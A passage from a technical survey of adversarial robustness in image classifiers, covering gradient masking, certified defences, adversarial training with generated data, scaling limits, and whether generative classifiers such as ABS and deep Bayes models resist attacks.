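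In the last row, the transferred attack also works better than the white-box one, which is a common sign of gradient masking. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, so the attack must be failing for some reason other than a lack of information. Other signs are that many steps do no more damage than one, or that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, fell from 18.5% to 7.4% on RobustBench after one more run of PGD and 30 of Square Attack.

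Accuracy should also fall to chance as the budget grows. With a max-norm budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical pictures apart. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper tested only the fast gradient sign method, which evidently did not produce the uniform grey pictures.

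### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The Lipschitz bounds of Szegedy and colleagues were an early attempt, but they were far too loose to be useful. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with such a proof. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack. One network on RobustBench has 32.24% certified and 32.64% measured accuracy at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy is almost exactly known, but it labels only 44.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The best uncertified networks label more than 70% of pictures correctly under every known attack, though a better attack might lower that figure.

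Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, can certify almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. The proof concerns the vote, not the underlying network, which may still be easy to fool. Since p comes from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of complete certainty. The method is also slow, and it suits the L2 norm much better than the max norm. A max-norm change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture can have an L2 norm of 1.74, and to cover that with σ = 0.25, no more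 than about two noisy copies in a trillion could get another label. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the copies harder to classify. In general, Huang and colleagues note, certified defences often cost a lot to run or do worse than adversarial training under actual attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it learns and training it on the altered pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, since earlier attacks were too slow to run during training. They gave equal weight to the loss on each original picture and the loss on its altered version. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error rate on pictures altered by this method from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still 81.4% confident on average in its remaining mistakes.

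Training had to use the attack to be effective. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate on adversarial examples between 86% and 90%, because random noise mostly misses the harmful directions. Adversarial training also helped a little on ordinary digits, lowering a larger network's error rate from 1.14% to 0.78%.

But a network that resists a one-step attack may still fail against PGD. Mądry and colleagues defined the goal without reference to a particular attack. They look for the weights θ that solve

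minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause for a picture x with label y. The outer minimization makes the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. If the worst-case loss for a picture is small enough, no permitted change can alter the label the network gives it.

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the inner maximum exactly. At a budget of 0.05, it lowers the two-pixel classifier's score by 0.05 × (3 + 4) = 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.15, so the label doesn't change. The method isn't exact for a deep network, so PGD is used to approximate the maximum. Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of pictures and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and PGD finds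 the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice.

The attack used in training has to be strong. In these experiments, networks trained with large one-step changes learned to recognise the narrow set of examples the method produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. The smallest MNIST networks could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against PGD gave every picture the same label. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss, presumably because a boundary that stays away from every training picture has to be more complicated.

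### Training on generated pictures

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 74% since 2017. These RobustBench figures are for a max-norm budget of 8/255, or very close to it, and results are dated by first publication.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| A loss that balances accuracy and robustness, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
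| 100 million generated pictures, 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million better generated pictures, 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated pictures, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Much of the later improvement comes from training on pictures made by diffusion models. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and adversarial training tends to overfit them, so robustness on test pictures starts to decline while the training loss is still falling. Generated pictures give the network new examples. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, networks of similar size reached 55.3% with no generated pictures, 63.4% with one million and 67.3% with 20 million, though the last also trained for longer.

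Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model as a teacher. They gave a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of a training picture and recorded the model's internal features. They then gave the classifier an adversarial version of the same picture and trained it to produce features from which a small extra network could predict the diffusion model's features. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow down classification.

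This raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without generated pictures, but only from 71.3% to 72.0% with 50 million of them. Replacing the diffusion model with a similar network trained to label noisy pictures lowered robust accuracy below that of the same method without a teacher, so the gain doesn't come simply from learning on noisy pictures. A simple classifier built on diffusion features alone resisted very small changes better than an ordinary network, but couldn't match adversarial training.

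On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, half as large, and the best published accuracy under AutoAttack was about 59.6% by mid-2024. In 2026, Huang and colleagues raised a modern convolutional network's robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 74.4% to 76.3%. Their results improve on matched networks trained without the diffusion features but don't beat the record on either dataset.

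### How far more computing power can go

The 2024 record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to predict how robust a network could get with more resources. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. For pictures of a given quality, they fitted the formula

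loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. Enlarging the network and the dataset shrinks the first two terms but not E. Better generated pictures lower E, but even with perfect ones, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy.

The formula was useful for planning because it indicated that earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they had used. A network with 79 million weights and more training pictures reached 71.6%, beating a 267-million-weight network that had taken as much computation to train. But getting close to the 90% limit would require about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips by the team's estimate. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to train the record network, so the prediction is a very large extrapolation.

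To explain the missing 10%, the team had three people and GPT-4, which handles both text and images, label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the record network got wrong. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and did clearly better on the unaltered versions. If they had labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class with confidence. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Leaving out all the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The invalid pictures therefore account for part of the apparent gap, but a real gap of up to 17 points remains. The human figures are rough, since all three people were on the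 research team. The match between the predicted limit and human accuracy may also be partly luck, because the invalid pictures were specific to one network.

### What adversarial training costs, and what it leaves open

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacking every training picture with the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, generated data has nearly closed the gap with an ordinary network of standard design, but on ImageNet the gap was still wide in 2022, when *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported that three vision transformers reached 80% to 83% with ordinary training and about ten percentage points less with adversarial training.

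Networks are also less robust to kinds of change they were not trained against. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. Accuracy also falls when the attack uses a different norm from training. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 changes had 85.0% accuracy, according to RobustBench's model tables on PyPI. A network of the same design trained against max-norm changes had 69.8%, as Huang and colleagues report. An L2 budget of 0.5 is less than a third of the L2 length that the max-norm budget allows, but an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

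Adversarial training helps with some ordinary image damage. On CIFAR-10 pictures with noise, blur and similar faults, a standard network in the PyPI tables scores 73.5%, and one trained against max-norm attacks scores 82.8%, though extra training data may explain part of the improvement. Methods designed for such faults reach 92.8%. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested networks on corruptions, masked pictures and changes of style, and found that adversarial training made ResNet-50s better at handling changes in structure but not in colour.

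Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, remained vulnerable in 2026 even with adversarially trained image encoders. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fixed and swapped in three such encoders. They altered pictures to fool the system with one encoder, and some of those pictures also fooled it with the others, without any further access. Pictures made with an ordinary encoder transferred poorly to the robust ones, so the robust encoders appear to share weaknesses of their own. The main test for untargeted attacks used a budget of 4/255, because at the more common 16/255 an attack can succeed just by spoiling the picture. The tests used open research systems, so they don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

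## The argument that generative classifiers should be more robust

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a discriminative classifier gives each class a region of image space far larger than the part occupied by real images of that class. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it looks nothing like the class.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed using a generative model and discounting its confidence wherever p(x) is low. They could not test this in 2015 because the generative models of the time didn't scale to datasets like ImageNet. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) extended the idea by using a separate model for each class. A picture labelled "bus" should contain the features of a bus, and a model of buses can be used to check whether it does.

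### Rejecting an input and labelling it correctly

The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a generative model can reject strange inputs, which would deal with fooling images. The second is that its labels are harder to flip, which would deal with adversarial examples. Either could be true without the other. Detecting every altered picture doesn't recover the right labels, and a classifier with stable labels may still classify random noise as a cat.

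One argument that a generative classifier's labels should be harder to flip is that it has to account for the whole picture, while a discriminative network can discard anything that doesn't help it choose a label. Another argument is geometric. Suppose a classifier scores each class by the distance from the picture to the nearest picture its model of that class can generate. If a photograph of a cat is 2 away from the nearest generated cat and 6 away from the nearest generated dog, a change of length r can increase the first distance by at most r and reduce the second by at most r. The label therefore can't flip until r reaches (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. Schott and colleagues derived a bound of this kind, with an extra term for how typical the generated picture is.

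Both claims require attacked inputs to be improbable under the true distribution of images. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma call this the "off-manifold" conjecture, because it places adversarial examples far from the thin region of image space where real pictures lie. The model's densities must also be accurate far from that region, although it has seen no training pictures there. Finally, the classifier must use those densities to make its decision. Several early defences used a generative model only to clean up the picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and Schott and colleagues point out that this classifier was as easy to fool as before.

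### Bayes' rule cancels p(x)

Even a generative classifier doesn't use p(x) to choose its label. Bayes' rule divides the score of every class by the same p(x), so it drops out of any comparison between two classes A and B:

p(A|x) / p(B|x) = [p(x|A) / p(x|B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

A generative classifier's confidence in one class over another depends only on the ratio of their likelihoods and how common each class is. For example, two equally common classes, A and B, might be normally distributed over a single number x, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The odds in favour of B are then exp(2x). At x = 1, a typical value for B, the classifier is 88% confident in B. At x = 10, the odds are 485 million to one, although p(x) is more than 10¹⁷ times smaller than at x = 1. The odds grow without limit far from the data, as they do in a ReLU network.

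Rejecting strange inputs therefore requires a separate rule. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma compute −log p(x) for the training pictures and reject a new picture if its value exceeds the training average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. This adds almost no computation, since the classifier has already computed the likelihoods.

Schott and colleagues changed Bayes' rule itself. They add a small constant η to the likelihood of every class before dividing:

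p(y|x) = [p(x|y) + η] / [sum over all classes c of (p(x|c) + η)]

(Their version also rescales the log-likelihoods.) With η = 0.01, the classifier of single numbers is still 86% confident at x = 1, but its confidence falls to 50% at x = 10, where η is much larger than both likelihoods. They tried the same formula on ordinary convolutional networks, and it didn't help with unrecognisable images. This is unsurprising, because a discriminative network's logits are not likelihoods and need not be small far from the data.

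### An exact model that is easy to fool

A generative classifier can know the true distribution perfectly and still fail. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, all independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Every value has a mean of +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B, and the classes are equally common. The logarithm of the odds in favour of A is then

0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀)

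The exact generative classifier answers A whenever the sum is positive, which makes it linear. A discriminative linear classifier with unlimited training data would learn the same boundary. For inputs from class A, the sum averages 500 with a standard deviation of 100, so an error occurs only when the sum is at least five standard deviations below average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million.

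Suppose an attacker subtracts 0.08 from every value of an input from class A. The sum of the values then averages −300, and the predicted label flips for 99.9% of these inputs. For a typical one, the classifier gives odds of about ten trillion to one in favour of the wrong class. The change to each value is less than a tenth of its normal variation, and the L2 norm of the whole change is 8, compared with 100 for a typical input.

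The marginal likelihood p(x) is almost no help in detecting this attack. It depends mainly on the squared distance from the input to the nearer of the two class means, which averages 10,000 for ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of about 141. After the attack, the nearer mean is class B's. The input's average value is now −0.03, which is 0.02 away from B's mean and adds only 10,000 × 0.02² = 4 to the squared distance. A threshold on p(x) that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs would reject about 5.3% of attacked ones. The distance argument also offers little protection. A typical input is 100 away from its own class mean and 100.5 from the other, so the bound covers only changes shorter than 0.25.

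One could object that B is now the right answer, since the altered input is more probable in class B. No classifier could do well here anyway, because shifting both classes by 0.05 towards each other makes them identical.

The problem remains even when a robust classifier exists. An additional measurement, with a mean of +3 in class A and −3 in class B and a standard deviation of 1, can represent an object's visible shape. A classifier that used only this measurement would still be right 99.8% of the time if the attacker shifted every value by 0.08. The exact generative classifier also uses the 10,000 faint values, because together they are more informative than the shape, and the same attack flips its label on about 86% of inputs. The attack raises the squared distance to the nearer mean by less than 40 on average, which is well within the normal variation. Knowing the true distributions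 gives the most accurate classifier for unaltered inputs, but that classifier need not be the most robust.

### A nearly exact model with undetectable errors

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a different counterexample, in which the attack doesn't change the most probable label under the true distribution. Fetaya and colleagues wanted to go beyond the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where the misclassified points lie on the spheres themselves. An imperfect generative model can still give such a point a low likelihood under the correct class. If the likelihood under the other class doesn't rise, p(x) falls and a detector can reject the point. Fetaya and colleagues asked whether a model very close to the true distribution would guarantee that errors can be detected this way.

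Their data consist of a ball of radius 1 and two shells around it. Nearly all inputs of class 0 lie in a thin shell just outside the ball, and nearly all inputs of class 1 lie in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3. A few inputs of each class lie inside the ball, but far more of them belong to class 0. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly. For class 0, it spreads probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

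For example, suppose the inputs have 3,072 dimensions, like a CIFAR-10 picture, and a thin shell surrounds a ball of radius 1 and ends at radius 1.02. Suppose also that the ball holds one in 10,000 inputs of class 0 and one in a million of class 1, so that an input inside it belongs to class 0 with 99% probability. In so many dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. Because the model spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and shell, it places only about one part in 10²⁶ of that class in the ball. This is far less than class 1's one in a million, so the model assigns everything in the ball to class 1 with near certainty.

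An attacker can now take almost any input from class 0, which is nearly half of all inputs, and move it inwards by at most 0.02, or 2% of its length. The true label is still class 0, but the model assigns the input to class 1 with high confidence. Under the model, p(x) rises by a factor of about 10²⁰, so a test for improbable inputs can't detect the attack. Yet the model is almost perfect by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference in log-probability between two distributions. The divergence here is below 0.01 in both directions, and adding dimensions can make it as small as desired.

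The model's mistake is confined to a region with hardly any data, so it barely affects the average loss that training minimises. But in high dimensions, half of all inputs can lie close to that region. This applies the concentration argument to a generative model. The construction rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that models of photographs fail in this way. Fetaya and colleagues note that the construction depends on the geometry of the data rather than on how the model learns.

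### When unfamiliar pictures get higher likelihoods

Real generative models are much less accurate than these, and their errors can make p(x) misleading even without an attacker. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a flow model. A flow transforms a picture through reversible steps into a list of numbers with a simple distribution, usually a normal one, so p(x) can be calculated exactly. They reported likelihoods in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a more probable picture.

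| Pictures | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on clothing (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 3.39 | 2.90 |
| Test pictures from the same dataset | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Another dataset | 2.39 (house numbers) | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| A single uniform shade | 0.59 (grey) | 0.34 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.77 | 8.69 |

Both models gave higher likelihoods to a dataset they had never seen than to their own training pictures. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test pictures was 1.07 bits per value, which over 3,072 values makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times more probable. Two other kinds of generative model ranked the datasets in the same order, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures than to house numbers.

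Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values as independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Pictures with the same average but half the spread then have a log-likelihood about 1,150 higher than the training pictures, because they lie closer to the average, where the model's probability density is highest. For this model, the most probable picture is the average itself, a blank one. Using an approximation, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that a simplified version of Glow gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 pictures, whatever the model's weights. They also raised the likelihood of pictures from both datasets by moving the pixel values towards grey.

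Based on the table, a threshold on p(x) should reject fooling images that look like static, but it could easily accept smooth or nearly blank ones. Some SPOOF images, which are mostly black, might pass.

Fetaya and colleagues found a similar problem between classes. They blended pairs of pictures from different classes in steps and computed the likelihood of each blend with flow models that included the label. On MNIST, the blends were much less probable than real digits, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the rejection threshold at every step. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more probable on average than the real photographs, and every blend from 1,179 pairs passed a threshold that rejected 21% of real test pictures.

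To find out why, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. Classification accuracy stayed high, at 98%, but the likelihoods of the blended images behaved like those of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The difference between the two datasets therefore comes from how much their images vary in ways unrelated to class. Good rejection on MNIST is weak evidence that the same method will work on photographs.

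### Class-conditional thresholds

A natural reply is to test p(x, y) instead of p(x), where y is the label the classifier has chosen. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also propose a threshold on this quantity. If an attack makes the classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog, p(x, dog) should be very low, even if p(x) is fairly normal.

But the label accounts for very little of the likelihood. With ten classes, knowing the label saves at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, while the Glow model needs about 10,600 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 test image. Training for likelihood alone therefore does little to make a model separate the classes. Without an added classification term, Fetaya and colleagues' flow model classified only 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

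Even a very confident classifier may not treat a wrong label as an outlier. With ten classes, a lead of about 14 in natural-log likelihood over each of the other classes is enough to guarantee 99.999% confidence in the correct one. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as 6, which is the same lead in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods of pictures are in the thousands and vary by far more than 14 between pictures, so a picture paired with the wrong label looks like a slightly less probable picture. The two-Gaussian example has the same problem, even though its model is exact. The correct class leads by 50 on a typical input, but the log-likelihood normally varies by about 71.

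This doesn't stop the classifier from choosing the right label on ordinary pictures, because the variation two classes share cancels out when it compares them, just as p(x) does. A threshold, however, is affected by all of that variation.

### Typicality and better densities

Another reply is to reject pictures that are too probable as well as ones that are too improbable. In a space of 3,072 independent standard normal values, the all-zero input has the highest density, but random inputs almost never come close to it. Their squared lengths nearly always lie within a few hundred of 3,072, and inputs in this range are called typical. A blank picture fails a typicality test because its likelihood is far too high. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggested this two-sided threshold in reply to Nalisnick and colleagues, but left it for later work.

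*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested a version that judges batches of, for example, 2, 10 or 25 pictures. This version can't separate datasets whose likelihoods overlap. When a Glow model was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR pictures were so similar to those of the faces that no threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR pictures and keep the faces. The overlap was smaller for two other kinds of model, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data. Judging a batch is also easier than judging one picture at a time, as a classifier usually has to.

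Typicality tests make more sense against fooling images than against small perturbations. In the two-Gaussian example, the attacked inputs have almost exactly the typical likelihood. An attacker who knows about the test can also aim for a likelihood in the accepted range.

Better models might still solve much of the rejection problem. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the models they tested captured low-level statistics rather than what the pictures show, and they cited work that detected unfamiliar pictures by comparing several models or by training on examples of outliers. More accurate densities could also help with labels if photographs are unlike the counterexamples, which depends on how much of the information about a class is in faint patterns that an attacker can change. The wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that a good deal of it is, and an accurate generative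 model would have to learn those patterns too.

### Accuracy and the amount of training data

Before adversarial examples, researchers compared generative and discriminative classifiers mainly on accuracy and on how much data they needed. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, showed that which kind performs better depends on the size of the training set. The usual view had been that discriminative classifiers were better, since modelling whole inputs is harder than choosing a label. Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Both produce a linear boundary, but they differ in how they choose the weights.

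With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it finds the best linear boundary, while naive Bayes finds one that is best only if its assumptions hold. But naive Bayes can come close to its own unlimited-data accuracy with far fewer examples. It estimates each value's distribution separately, by counting or averaging, and the number of examples needed to get all these estimates roughly right grows only with log n, where n is the number of values per input. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, which can take a number of examples proportional to n. Going from the 784 values of an MNIST digit to the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 picture raises log n by a fifth but nearly quadruples n. The result for naive Bayes assumes that a fixed share of the values carry information about the class and that the values don't depend too strongly on one another.

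Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small datasets. Naive Bayes generally did better with few examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number grew. Xue and Titterington's *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* used further experiments and simulations to question how reliable this pattern is. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to more than two classes and to the loss that logistic regression minimises. They also trained both classifiers on features from large pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every case, but the crossover appeared only with networks pretrained on labelled pictures.

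None of this work tested attacks, but a generative classifier that needs fewer training examples might avoid some of the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin traced to overfitting.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, make a related argument for modern networks. Once a discriminative network has found a shortcut that fits most of its training pictures, such as the background behind a bird, the loss on those pictures is close to zero, so training does little to make it learn anything else. A generative model has to keep learning the rest of the picture. On each of five datasets where such shortcuts fail for some groups or in new settings, their generative classifiers did better than classifiers trained the ordinary way. On one set of bird photographs, accuracy for the worst-affected group was 79% with the generative classifier and 32% with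 ordinary training.

They traced part of the advantage to a preference for features that vary little within each class. In an artificial task, a linear generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when they made the reliable feature four times noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary data and on data where the shortcut failed.

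That preference can be a weakness under attack. The linear generative classifier weights each independent feature by the difference between its class means, divided by its variance, so a faint but very consistent feature gets a large weight. In the earlier example of a strong measurement and a faint one, this rule gives the same weights as the most accurate linear classifier, so the generative classifier is just as easy to fool.

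## Tests of generative classifiers before diffusion models

In an early test of a generative image classifier in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a network that models pictures and labels together. The network is trained to fill in hidden values, sometimes including the label, from the rest, and it classifies a picture by filling in the label. The fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate on MNIST from 0.88% to 97.5%, slightly worse than the 89.4% of an ordinary maxout network under the same attack.

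Goodfellow and colleagues picked this model because an attacker can compute gradients through its whole classification procedure. Other generative models of the time either blocked the gradient or needed a separate discriminative classifier on top to label digits well, and an attack might have exploited only that classifier. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resist adversarial examples, but that some other form of generative training might still help. A test of one model can't support a much stronger conclusion, especially since this model was trained partly to predict labels from pixels.

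### Analysis by synthesis

Four years later, Schott and colleagues built a generative classifier for MNIST that resisted many attacks. They called it analysis by synthesis (ABS) because it labels a digit by trying to redraw it.

ABS contains ten variational autoencoders, each trained on pictures of a different digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder, which turns the latent vector back into a picture. Because the decoder for 7s is trained only on 7s, it can draw many kinds of 7 but is bad at drawing anything else.

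To label a picture x, ABS searches each class c for the latent vector z that gives the highest score:

score_c(x) = maximum over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − ‖z‖² / 2 ] + constant

G_c(z) is the image the decoder generates from z. The first term penalises differences between this image and x, the second penalises unusual latent vectors, and σ sets the balance between them. The score approximates the logarithm of p(x|c), and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

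The encoder could supply z in a single step, but it is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS uses it only during training. To classify an image, ABS tries 8,000 random latent vectors for each class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, which makes classification very slow.

The last step is the modified Bayes' rule with the constant η, which flattens the confidence when every class has a low likelihood. Schott and colleagues set η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 90%. To find fooling images, they started from noise and changed the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen digit to 90%. This search produced unrecognisable images for both an ordinary convolutional network and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but ABS did not give such images high confidence. A generative classifier can therefore solve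 the problem of fooling images on MNIST, at least against this search.

### A lower bound on the smallest harmful change

The distance argument in the previous section also implies a minimum size for any perturbation that changes the label ABS gives an image.

Write d_y for the distance from x to the best drawing of the correct class, and d_c for the distance to the closest picture that the decoder of a wrong class can draw. Combining the two inequalities that Schott and colleagues derived shows that the label can't flip to c under any change with an L2 norm below

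(d_c − d_y) / 2 − σ²‖z‖² / [2(d_c + d_y)]

where z is the latent vector behind the best drawing of the correct class. If d_y is 3, d_c is 5, σ is 1 and ‖z‖² is 8, this distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The bound for a picture is the smallest such distance over all the wrong classes.

The average bound on the MNIST test digits was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko with similar accuracy. But the calculation assumes that the search finds the closest image that the model of each wrong class can generate. If the search misses that image, d_c and the bound will both be too large. Schott and colleagues expect such errors to be small because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions. The smallest successful changes they found had a median L2 norm of 2.3, far above the average bound.

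### Results under different norms

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on every digit and kept the smallest change that worked. The search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, so the team estimated the gradients by changing pixels slightly and recording how the scores changed. They also used attacks that need only the model's predicted labels, and designed one for ABS. This attack moves the digit a little at a time towards the best drawing of the most likely wrong class.

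The table shows accuracy under all attacks combined. In the last row, the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels, but by any amount. "Rounded" means the classifier first turns every pixel fully black or fully white.

| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, rounded | Mądry and colleagues | ABS | ABS, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
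| L2 norm of 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Max norm of 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS is much more robust than the other models under the L2 norm, but it loses most of its accuracy under the max norm. The rounded version resists max-norm changes well, but so does an ordinary network with rounding, which keeps 64% accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can't change how a fully black or white pixel is rounded, only how the grey pixels at the edges of strokes are. Much of the rounded version's max-norm robustness therefore comes from the rounding, which would not help on photographs.

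Mądry and colleagues trained their network for exactly this limit of 0.3. Schott and colleagues object that the limit therefore favours that network, and that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour rounded ABS. The median smallest change was 0.34 for the adversarially trained network and 0.44 for rounded ABS, which supports their objection. For plain ABS, it was only 0.23.

A much cruder classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training digit, kept 53% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm of 1.5. This was higher than the adversarially trained network's accuracy, although the nearest-neighbour classifier scored only 96.9% on unaltered digits. Labelling a digit by its distance to examples of each class apparently gives some protection under the L2 norm, even without a good model of how digits vary.

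Many of the perturbations that changed ABS's label produced digits that looked halfway between two classes, so it is debatable whether the new labels were mistakes. But ABS can also be too stable, since it did poorly on images altered so that people see a different digit.

### Deep Bayes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma compared several generative and discriminative classifiers built from similar parts, and called the generative ones deep Bayes classifiers. These also use variational autoencoders, but all classes share one set of networks. For each class, the classifier draws ten random latent vectors from the encoder and averages the resulting likelihoods, which is much faster than searching for the best latent vector, as ABS does.

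Each model connects a picture x, a label y and a latent vector z, and the models differ in the order in which they generate the three:

| Model | Type | Joint probability of x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | Generative | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z, y) |
| GFY | Generative | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z, y) |
| GBZ | Generative | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) |
| GBY | Generative | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) |
| DFX | Discriminative | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z, x) |
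| DBX | Discriminative | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) |
| DFZ | In between | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z, x) |

In DFX and DBX, p(x) is the same for every class and cancels, so the classifier doesn't have to model pictures. DFZ does model them, but it predicts the label directly from the picture and the latent vector z. A B in the name stands for "bottleneck", meaning the picture and the label are connected only through z. ABS has the same structure as GFY.

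These models worked poorly on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the unaltered pictures correctly. A much deeper generative model, PixelCNN++, reached 72.4%, still far below the accuracy of an ordinary network. Li and colleagues therefore used a two-class task, aeroplanes against frogs, and attacked only the 1,577 test pictures that every model labelled correctly.

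The next table shows accuracy under two white-box attacks. The momentum attack resembles projected gradient descent (PGD) but also uses a running average of past gradients, which helps it get past small bumps in the loss.

| Model | MNIST, 0.3, PGD | MNIST, 0.3, momentum | Two classes, 0.05, PGD | Two classes, 0.05, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 32.5% | 5.6% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| Other generative models | 5.6–9.0% | 1.5–9.0% | 67–68% | 56–60% |
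| DBX | 6.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| DFX and DFZ | 0% | 0% | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3–0.4% |

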